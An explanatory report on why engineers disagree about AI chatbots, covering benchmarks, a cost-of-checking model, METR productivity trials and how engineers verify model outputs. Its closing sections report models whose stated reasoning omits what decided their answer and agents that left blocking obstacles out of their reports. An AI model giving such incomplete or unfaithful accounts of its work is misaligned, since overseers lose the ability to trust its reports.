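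Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, which range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026, the leading models met about two thirds of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models reached the standard for an employee. Engineers could disagree about whether a draft that is two thirds right saves them work or creates more.

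Hong and colleagues also explain why benchmarks can make models look better than they are at real work. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. An enthusiast who follows benchmark scores and a sceptic who judges by her own projects may both have their facts right.

Chance adds to the disagreement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Repetition alone explains much of this drop. If its errors are independent, a model that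 is right 97% of the time gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time.

With four tries, the same five models got at least one right answer in every family. Their errors are inconsistent, so one engineer can get a wrong answer where a colleague with nearly the same question gets a right one. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' errors. An engineer who asks a chatbot to read dimensions off a drawing may therefore see more mistakes than one who pastes in code, although the exam's published examples show everyday scenes rather than technical drawings.

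The unevenness may also be getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026), who co-wrote the study of consultants, makes this point about Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest public model, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (fluent but false statements). The coffee mugs suggest that he is too generous about pictures. If he is right about other work, engineers will probably disagree more, because they can look up whether a function exists but can argue at length over whether a design shows good judgement.

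### The cost of checking

A chatbot that is often wrong can still be useful if its errors are quick to find. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, interviewed 19 heavy users of LLMs between April and July 2024, about half of them data scientists or engineers. Some said that half or more of their attempts produced nothing useful, but that they lost little time because they noticed quickly. Checking takes longer for some civil engineers. In *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes studied 17 American engineers with up to ten years' experience. One was wary of AI's accuracy and preferred to work without it, because "having to review it takes just as much time as doing it myself".

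A simple model shows how both can be right. The expected cost of a task, in minutes, is:

Cost with the chatbot = prompting + checking + (error rate × share caught × repair time) + (error rate × share missed × loss)

The loss is the time an error takes up later if nobody catches it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two engineers each have a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. Both need 5 minutes to write the prompt and 20 minutes to fix an error. The chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and both engineers catch 95% of its errors. The software engineer checks the code in 10 minutes by running tests, and the loss from a missed error is 60 minutes. The structural engineer checks a calculation by redoing it, which takes 50 minutes, and the loss from a missed error is 3,000 minutes.

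| Minutes | Code with tests | Structural calculation redone by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 10 | 50 |
| Repairing caught errors (0.20 × 0.95 × 20) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Missed errors (0.20 × 0.05 × loss) | 0.6 | 30 |
| **Total with the chatbot** | **19.4** | **88.8** |
| By hand, with no errors | 60 | 60 |
| By hand, with 1% missed errors | 60.6 | 90 |

If people made no mistakes, the chatbot would save the software engineer about 41 minutes and add about 29 to the structural engineer's work. Both use the same chatbot, with the same error rate, and are equally good at catching its mistakes. The software engineer would become an enthusiast and the structural engineer a sceptic, without either misjudging anything.

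The structural engineer's firm "no" assumed that she never makes mistakes by hand. If 1% of hand calculations contain an error that nobody catches, the manual totals rise to 60.6 minutes for the software engineer and 90 for the structural engineer. The software engineer's decision stays the same, but the structural engineer's total is now 1.2 minutes lower with the chatbot. She also misses errors in 1% of the chatbot's answers (20% are wrong, and she misses 5% of those), so her expected loss is 30 minutes either way. The only difference is the work itself, which takes 58.8 minutes with the chatbot and 60 without it.

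The near tie depends on the structural engineer catching 95% of the chatbot's errors. If she caught 90%, her total would rise to 118.6 minutes, far above the 90 for manual work. The same change would add less than half a minute to the software engineer's total. The structural engineer's decision therefore depends on how many errors she misses, which she is unlikely to know.

A better chatbot would help her less than the software engineer might expect. Even if it never made a mistake, she would still spend 55 minutes prompting and checking if she redid every calculation. Her working time would hardly fall, although she would avoid the losses from missed errors. She can't drop the check either, because at a 20% error rate the expected time would then be 605 minutes.

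The software engineer can tolerate a much higher error rate. At 50%, the code would still take only 26 minutes, which is why heavy users can put up with so many failures. Skipping the tests would be slightly faster in this example, at 17 minutes. Testing saves time only if a missed bug takes up more than about 73 minutes, as many bugs in live systems do.

The interviews by Rethink Priorities show a weakness in this kind of reasoning. Almost none of the heavy users described a systematic way of checking for errors. They could count the failures they noticed but not the ones they missed, and so may have overrated the chatbot. The model also can't put an injury into minutes. A loss of 3,000 minutes is 50 hours of redesign, not a collapsed floor. (A later section covers ways to make checking cheaper.)

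### Which model the engineer has used

Two engineers who argue about "AI" may have different products in mind. Differences between models are the best-supported cause of disagreement here, because researchers have measured them directly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee uses Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to show that the best model depends on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1, at 166 against 164, and holds the record for mathematics at 170. But it scores lower than Fable 5.1 for software engineering, at 164 against 167.

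Opinions can also go out of date within months. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. An engineer who gave up on an agent after it failed in the spring may underestimate what agents can do now, even if that judgment was correct at the time.

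How useful engineers find a chatbot also depends on how much they can spend. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An engineer with a free account, or a small allowance from an employer, can't run nearly as many attempts or leave an agent to work for hours. Employers also decide which AI tools their staff may use. Some of the civil engineers in Volpe and colleagues' study had private, customised AI models at work, while others worked for organisations that blocked every public AI platform on company devices.

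It is less certain how much of the disagreement between engineers comes from these differences. The studies measured differences between models, but none compared the opinions of engineers who used different models. Jackson and colleagues found a wide range of use even when every pair had the same model, so model version can't be the whole explanation.

### Skill with the chatbot

Practice seems to change what people ask for. In all three pairs that had the chatbot write their entire design, at least one partner had extensive experience with LLMs from work or university. These pairs first discussed how best to use it, then gave it more requirements and constraints as they worked. Three pairs are too few to establish a cause, though, and people who like chatbots also get more practice with them.

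Judging from interviews and chat logs, the most useful thing for engineers to learn is to give the chatbot context. Khojah and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT details of the project affected people's experience more than good grammar did. Requests to modify existing work went better than requests to generate something new, partly because the user had to paste in the work. Full sentences got more accurate answers than strings of keywords, but people who typed keywords found ChatGPT just as useful. Engineers' judgments of a chatbot's usefulness evidently don't always reflect its accuracy.

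Some ways of using a chatbot waste time. One pair in Jackson and colleagues' study sent prompt after prompt to get a diagram in a valid format, then gave up. Some participants in Khojah and colleagues' study spent a long time rewording prompts in the hope of perfect code, when they could have fixed a slightly faulty version themselves. Someone who works like this could truthfully report that the chatbot slowed them down.

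The consultants' experiment provides the only randomised evidence on skill in these studies. Some of the consultants with GPT-4 received an overview of how to write prompts. On the problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, the groups with AI did worse than the group without it, whether or not they had received the overview, so the overview did not protect people from following a wrong answer.

### Familiarity with the code or the domain

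Engineers who know a subject well can catch a chatbot's errors more easily, but they also need the chatbot less. In the example above, a developer who knows the code well enough to do the task by hand in 20 minutes gains almost nothing from using a chatbot, which takes 19.4 minutes in total. A newcomer who would need three hours by hand gains a great deal, since the total would be only 23 minutes even if they caught just half of the errors. But for the structural calculation, catching only half of the errors would raise the total to 357 minutes, because each missed error adds so much time. Inexperienced engineers may therefore gain the most from a chatbot on low-risk tasks and lose the most on critical ones.

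Some of the software professionals in Khojah and colleagues' study valued ChatGPT for learning an unfamiliar technology, but one Android developer thought that people who lack the basics of a subject should not use it at all. In Jackson and colleagues' bicycle-parking study, a novice still wanted help from more senior developers, because novices don't know what they are missing. Yet the novice pairs examined the chatbot's answers as carefully as the experienced pairs did. The study had only four novice pairs, however, and Jackson and colleagues point out that novices in studies of coding have accepted answers more readily.

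Experts often know things that a chatbot has had no chance to learn. Khojah and colleagues' participants put less trust in answers about complex, company-specific work, especially where the technology had little public documentation. One participant said the chatbot would need a lot of context about a giant backend system before it could recommend anything. An engineer who has maintained such a system for ten years has more of that context to explain than a newer colleague, and can also do more of the work without the chatbot.

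The evidence that familiarity affects usefulness comes mainly from interviews in these studies. The next section covers trials by METR, a research organisation, that tested this more directly with developers working on code they knew well.

### Who answers for a mistake

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the drawings and calculations for a project and takes legal responsibility for them. One of the civil engineers in Volpe and colleagues' study gave this as a reason for caution: "Your name goes on the document signed and sealed." The engineer saw a lot of risk in AI and worried that engineers who use it on the job think less and use it as a crutch. Software engineers seldom sign for a program in this way, and their employer usually bears most of the cost of a bug.

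In the cost model, responsibility determines whose time an engineer counts. An engineer who will answer for a missed error has to include the whole loss, while one who won't may count only the time spent prompting and checking. Rethink Priorities interviewed a cybersecurity worker who relied almost entirely on an LLM both to propose security checks and to validate them. This was convenient for the user, but Rethink Priorities notes that it could worry an employer. Some of the heavy users also mentioned uncertainty about who is liable when an LLM makes a mistake.

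Chatbots can also save time for some people in a company while creating work for others. For *AI use in Software Engineering*, Bednar and Welch (2025) interviewed seven senior software engineers four times each in 2023 and 2024. By the last round, the seniors said that junior colleagues liked how quick and easy the tools were, and that managers wanted the promised savings. The seniors had to deal with code that was undocumented or didn't match its documentation. They concluded that the losses far exceeded the early productivity gains, and felt that management wasn't listening.

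These accounts come from one side, because Bednar and Welch did not interview the juniors or the managers. They recruited through personal contacts and took notes on conversations of about 15 minutes instead of recording them. They also hold strong views, and call generative AI tools "fundamentally unreliable". Still, their explanation doesn't require anyone to be foolish, because a junior who finishes a feature in 20 minutes and a senior who later spends a day working out what it does can both be describing their own experience accurately.

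Liability is a plausible cause of disagreement, but the evidence for it comes from interviews. None of these studies compares engineers who sign for their work with engineers who don't on the same task with the same chatbot. The civil engineers also differ from software engineers in other ways, such as how easily they can test a result, so their caution may not come from liability alone.

### Professional identity and fear for one's job

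Enthusiasts sometimes suspect that sceptics are protecting their craft or their jobs, and some engineers do want to do the thinking themselves. One pair in the bicycle-parking study preferred to work things out together rather than have the chatbot design the app. Jackson and colleagues also cite research showing that some user interface designers avoid generative AI to keep control of their work.

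Fear for one's job is harder to connect with scepticism. Tabarsi and colleagues' early adopters generally thought their own jobs were safe but worried about entry-level positions. Several of Rethink Priorities' heavy users likewise saw junior, freelance and gig workers as most at risk. Rethink Priorities adds that people may underestimate the threat to their own jobs because thinking about it is stressful. Both groups used LLMs regularly, so people who worry about jobs don't necessarily reject chatbots. In the Strathclyde survey, too, frequent users of ChatGPT were about as apprehensive as occasional ones.

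Most of these studies recruited chatbot users, so they provide little evidence about engineers who refuse to use chatbots at all. It is also hard to identify people's motives from interviews. The non-user who doubted that explaining the problem would be quicker than solving it may have been defending a skill. But under the cost model, skipping the chatbot also makes sense for anyone who can finish a task in little more time than it takes to write the prompt and check the answer.

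## Can engineers tell how much a chatbot speeds up their work?

In Omni Calculator's survey of American engineers, 93.4% of those who use AI said it had saved them time. Most engineers do a job only once, so they have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR has run two randomised trials that measured how long work took with and without AI. In the first, software developers thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

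### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

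Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Random assignment kept developers from using AI mainly on the tasks that suited it, which would have made the comparison unfair.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and were paid $150 an hour. Tasks took two hours on average. The developers recorded their own times and usually their screens. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

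Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for this. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures work out as follows:

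| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The slowdown may have been small, since the interval starts at 2%. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even if it added only 2% to the time, those who thought it had saved 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points.

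The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. They could tell which tasks would take longer, although they couldn't predict how AI would change the time a task took.

### Why it felt faster

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

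Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the developers' close knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and the models' lack of knowledge that the developers had never written down. Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, which supports the idea that familiarity reduces the benefit of a chatbot. The researchers warn that they had too little data to be sure of any single cause.

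The fifth cause was probably the developers' optimism about the AI. They were free to ignore it, so if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and lost very little time. The experiment may also have contributed to the slowdown, since several developers said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

The reason they misjudged it is less clear. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. They may also have overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved 20% must think it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, when it would actually have taken 100. Experience did little to correct their estimate of the time saved, which fell only from 24% before the study to 20% after it.

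Task times vary so much by chance that the effect is hard to see, even for someone who keeps careful records. With 246 tasks, the trial's estimate of the effect still had an interval from 2% to 39%. Suppose one developer records 20 tasks, half of them with AI, and their times vary as much as those in the trial. If AI made no difference, she could still find that tasks with AI took anywhere from 42% less time to 72% more. But chance should make some people too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so it does not explain why the developers as a group were too optimistic.

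The slowdown was measured in one setting, with tools from early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with weaker tools, in which 96 Google engineers worked on the same complex task. It estimates that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Those engineers were not working on code they had maintained for years.

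### METR's second trial

METR began another experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they no longer trust the experiment to measure the current effect of AI.

The experiment covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI might be expected to help more, but the intervals overlap too much to tell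 whether it did.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

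A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI shortens six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40. If she submits only the first six, the trial measures a time saving of 5%, although AI would save her 27% across all ten.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while a developer works on something else, and she then spends 10 minutes checking the result, she could report 10 minutes or 50.

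METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. One weakness in its argument is that the missing developers and tasks were ones with high *expected* benefits, and METR's first trial showed that developers' expectations can be badly wrong. A preference for working with AI doesn't prove that it is faster either, since many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down on average.

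### Do some developers gain much more than others?

A March 2026 reanalysis of METR's published data estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much. For the developer who gained the most, the estimated speedup was 25%.

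These differences are uncertain. The reanalysis gives no confidence intervals, and the one-hour threshold was chosen partly because it produced a larger difference. But the statistical method pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, which may understate the differences, and the keenest users were not in the data. As a rough guess at the effect of selection, the average speedup would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and they resembled those with the largest gains.

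Two colleagues can therefore disagree because one gains more from AI. That was already true in early 2025, when AI appeared to speed up some of the 16 developers even though it slowed the group down. But the difference between no speedup and a 25% speedup is too small to explain why one engineer says AI has tripled her speed while another finds it useless. They may be doing very different tasks or using different models, or at least one of them may be wrong.

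### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

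This solves several problems of the second trial. Enthusiasts have less reason to refuse, participants can't hold back tasks, and time spent waiting for an agent doesn't count. But without a group working unaided, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The answer depends on how long the task would take without AI:

| If people without AI needed | Opus 4.6 would make them | Fable 5 would make them |
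|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2 times as fast | 3.6 times as fast |
| 8 hours | no faster | 1.8 times as fast |
| 6.7 hours | slower (19% more time) | 1.5 times as fast |
| 4.4 hours | much slower (82% more time) | no faster |

The last row is unlikely, because Opus 4.6 would have to do far more harm than the much weaker models of early 2025 did. So Fable 5 probably speeds people up on this task, but the pilot can't show by how much.

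The pilot also tested a single task, which suited an agent because it could change the script, time it and try again. Maintaining a large project with years of history is different, and so is preparing a structural design that no program can score. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. Even so, the difference between the models is a reason to ask which one a colleague used.

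### What people report and what companies record

Most other recent evidence comes from people's own estimates or from company records. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

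Two engineers with the same experience of AI can give very different answers about how much it speeds up their work, and both can be right. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her ten. She can honestly report a tenfold speedup, but without AI she wouldn't have built the dashboard at all, and it may not matter much to the project. Another engineer who did the same work but didn't count the dashboard could report a much smaller speedup. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* therefore separates the gain on tasks people did before AI from the gain on their new tasks and the gain in value.

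METR suspects that some answers were too high. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They know about the first trial, so they may be more realistic than others, or they may be overcorrecting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

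Even with records of what people did with AI, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The staff had chosen to use AI on all of these tasks, and METR treats the figures as a rough upper limit, suggesting that the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

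Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic depend heavily on what is measured. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the company's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The median answer in Anthropic's March staff survey was that AI had multiplied output by four. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5.

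He gets this estimate by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, total output then grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, because the other half of the work doesn't get faster. The estimate falls a little if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

Kwa's estimate falls further if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the factor for Anthropic's code is near the middle of that range, the estimate drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa presents all this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

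Even with better access to a company's data, estimates vary widely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure also describes the whole company's progress, which depends on computing power as well as on how fast engineers work.

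The largest set of company records suggests that an engineer can speed up without her team finishing much more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared early adopters of AI coding tools with later adopters and non-adopters, using data from about 700 firms. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code updates for review. The number of finished tasks rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%.

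The extra code piled up in review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the updates for changes. An engineer who writes code faster may not notice this if colleagues do the reviewing. The senior engineers in Bednar and Welch's interviews made the same complaint.

Counting finished tasks is also an imperfect way to measure speed, because tasks differ in size. Shore (2026) argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that a software team's speed can't be measured objectively, since nothing the team produces comes in standard units. To check whether task sizes had changed, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task should take, and found no sign that tasks had grown after firms adopted AI.

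### How much weight does a colleague's report deserve?

A colleague's claim that AI makes her 20% faster is weak evidence that it makes her faster at all. In METR's first trial, developers estimated, on average, that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. The 40-point gap between their estimate and the measured result can't be assumed to apply to every such claim, because METR measured it in 16 people, most of them new to Cursor, using models that are now long out of date. None of these trials cover mechanical, civil or electrical engineers, so nobody knows how accurate Omni Calculator's 93.4% figure is.

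Claims of larger speedups on particular tasks are more believable. If a job that normally takes two days took two hours with AI, ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the difference. But the claim applies only to that job, which the engineer may have picked because AI was good at it, and the two hours may not include the time a colleague spent reviewing the result.

Engineers who say a chatbot slowed them down may also be wrong. Developers in the first trial were too optimistic on average, but that doesn't make a sceptic's estimate accurate. A sceptic still has to guess how long the job would have taken without the chatbot, and may remember one wasted hour better than several small time savings.

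An engineer who wants better evidence can run a version of METR's first trial on her own work. She would write down each task before starting it, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record the time, including any review and rework. If her task times vary as much as those in the trial, about a dozen tasks could be enough to show that AI halves her time. She would need about 120 tasks to detect a saving of 20%, and she would probably switch to a different model before finishing them.

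## What can an engineer not check in a language model's answer?

Engineers rely every day on software whose code they have never read. A structural engineer, for example, may use a finite element program, which divides a part into small elements and computes the stress in each. Both this program and a chatbot are opaque to her, so opacity alone can't justify distrusting only the chatbot. But she can test the program's results in several ways without following the calculation, and most of those tests don't work on a chatbot's answers.

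### How an engineer checks a finite element program

The program's manual states the equations it solves. For a simple linear analysis, these reduce to *Ku* = *f*, where *f* lists the loads, *K* describes the stiffness of the part, and *u* lists the displacements the program has to find. The engineer can use the theory to check the program against textbook cases and to work out when not to use it. A linear analysis assumes that the part deforms only slightly and springs back afterwards, so she knows in advance that it won't show what happens once the steel yields.

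She can even estimate the error in a result without knowing the right answer, using what engineers call a convergence test. Smaller elements give a better approximation, and mathematicians have worked out the rate of improvement for each type of element. Suppose the peak stress is 180 megapascals (MPa) with 10 mm elements, 195 with 5 mm elements and 198.75 with 2.5 mm elements. Halving the element size added 15 MPa the first time and 3.75 the next, a quarter as much. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, they will add only another 1.25 MPa in total, and the stress will settle at 200 MPa.

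A colleague who runs the same file on the same version of the software gets the same stress, except perhaps in the last digits. When a new version comes out, the company can keep using the old one until it has rerun its own test cases on the new one.

None of this protects an engineer who skips the tests. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sprang a leak and sank in a fjord. The designers' finite element model had underestimated the shear stress in some walls by about 47% because its mesh was too coarse in places, an error that a finer mesh would have exposed.

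Ordinary engineering software can also be opaque in practice. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) note that engineers describe rule-based design tools as black boxes because the chains of rules are too long to trace, even though every rule is explicit. So chatbots differ from these tools more in which tests an engineer can run on the result than in how much of the process she can see.

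### Which of these tests work on a chatbot?

A chatbot can print the right equation without using it to calculate the number that follows. A finite element program computes its results from the equations in its manual, unless it has a bug, whereas a chatbot predicts both the equation and the number token by token, like the rest of its text.

In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o calculate force by multiplying mass by acceleration 100 times. Its answers were off by 13.7% on average because it made mistakes in the multiplication. When they told it to use Python code, every answer was right. An engineer can check the arithmetic by reading and rerunning such code, but she still has to judge whether the chatbot picked the right formula and inputs.

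Many engineering questions have no formula. One is whether a requirement, meaning a statement of what a system must do, is faulty. In a September 2026 experiment, reported in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic review 13 requirements for a small robotic device for the International Space Station. Each model did the review 100 times. Three evaluators from the research team had already agreed which requirements were unnecessary, ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise faulty. Their answer key contained 117 yes-or-no judgements, about 30 of which marked a fault.

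In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 11% of the judgements where nothing was wrong. That is about ten real faults and ten false ones, with 20 faults missed. OpenAI's GPT-5 found more, at 47%, but its false alarm rate was 24%. (The abstract credits the 47% to the best Anthropic model, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

An engineer can tell little from one run about how the next will go. Across runs with the same prompt and requirements, Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the faults. A model's temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and setting it to zero does not always remove this variation, though engineers sometimes expect it to. When Shefa and colleagues tried that with GPT-5.4, it still found between 20% and 50% of the faults, depending on the run.

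Running a language model many times shows how consistent its answers are, but no theorem links that consistency to correctness. A convergence test in a finite element program is different, because smaller elements bring the result closer to the exact solution. In all 100 runs, Opus 4.7 flagged none of the requirements that the evaluators had judged unnecessary, so an engineer comparing the runs would have seen perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

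The results by type of fault come closest here to a known region of validity. Opus 4.7 typically missed about half of the ambiguous requirements and almost nine in ten of the incorrect ones. Shefa and colleagues suggest that ambiguity often shows in the wording, but a reviewer has to know what the system is for to tell that a requirement is incorrect or unnecessary. These miss rates are useful, but measuring them took an expert answer key and 100 runs, and they apply to only one model.

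One model's test results may not apply to the next model. GPT-5 found 47% of the faults, GPT-5.1 found 27%, GPT-5.4 found 40% and GPT-5.5 found 30%. Anthropic's models improved more steadily, from 3% for Opus 4.1 to 33% for Opus 4.7, with one small drop in between. A company that tested GPT-5 and then moved to GPT-5.1 would have been relying on outdated results.

These percentages are probably lower than a careful user would get, because the prompt contained no worked examples. They also depend on the material. On a second set of requirements, written by students and full of obvious faults, GPT-5 found 61% of the faults and its false alarm rate fell to 3%. The study compared the models with an agreed answer key, not with a single engineer, who would also miss some faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

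### Does a chatbot's explanation show how it reached the answer?

An engineer who can't trace a calculation might ask the chatbot to explain it. "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model" (Anthropic, 2025) compares one such explanation with the computation inside Claude. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but isn't the method it had used.

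The steps a reasoning model writes before its answer can influence what it writes next, but they can also omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. An engineering version might ask for a weld size and mention that a senior colleague suggested 8 mm. If the model answers 6 mm without the remark and 8 mm with it, the remark changed the answer, and a faithful account would include it. Chen and colleagues ran such tests on reasoning models in 2025, and the models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

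Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the test covered only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which the written steps tended to be faithful when the model needed them to get the answer. It also cites evidence that a model can keep writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. The steps are therefore probably more informative for a long load calculation than for a question the model could have answered immediately.

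An engineer can roughly test the factor given as decisive in a chatbot's explanation by changing it and asking again, an approach based on a measure in *Position* (2026). If a chatbot recommends stainless steel for a bracket because of salt spray, but also recommends it for the same bracket in a dry office, salt spray probably didn't decide the choice. Some researchers instead look for unfaithful reasoning inside the network. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) follow how the model's computation develops from layer to layer as it writes each token, and train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning goes wrong. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this because the vendor doesn't give them access to the model's internals.

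How much this matters depends on the question. If a chatbot sets out a complete calculation, the engineer can check every line, and a sound calculation supports its result however the model arrived at it. The explanation for 36 + 59 supported its answer in this way. But when the answer depends on a judgement, such as whether the soil data are good enough for a shallow foundation, the engineer may have only the stated reasons to go on, and something else in her prompt may have produced the recommendation.

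Chatbots that work as agents also report on what they have done, and these reports can leave things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. On most of the company's other tests for unwanted behaviour, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

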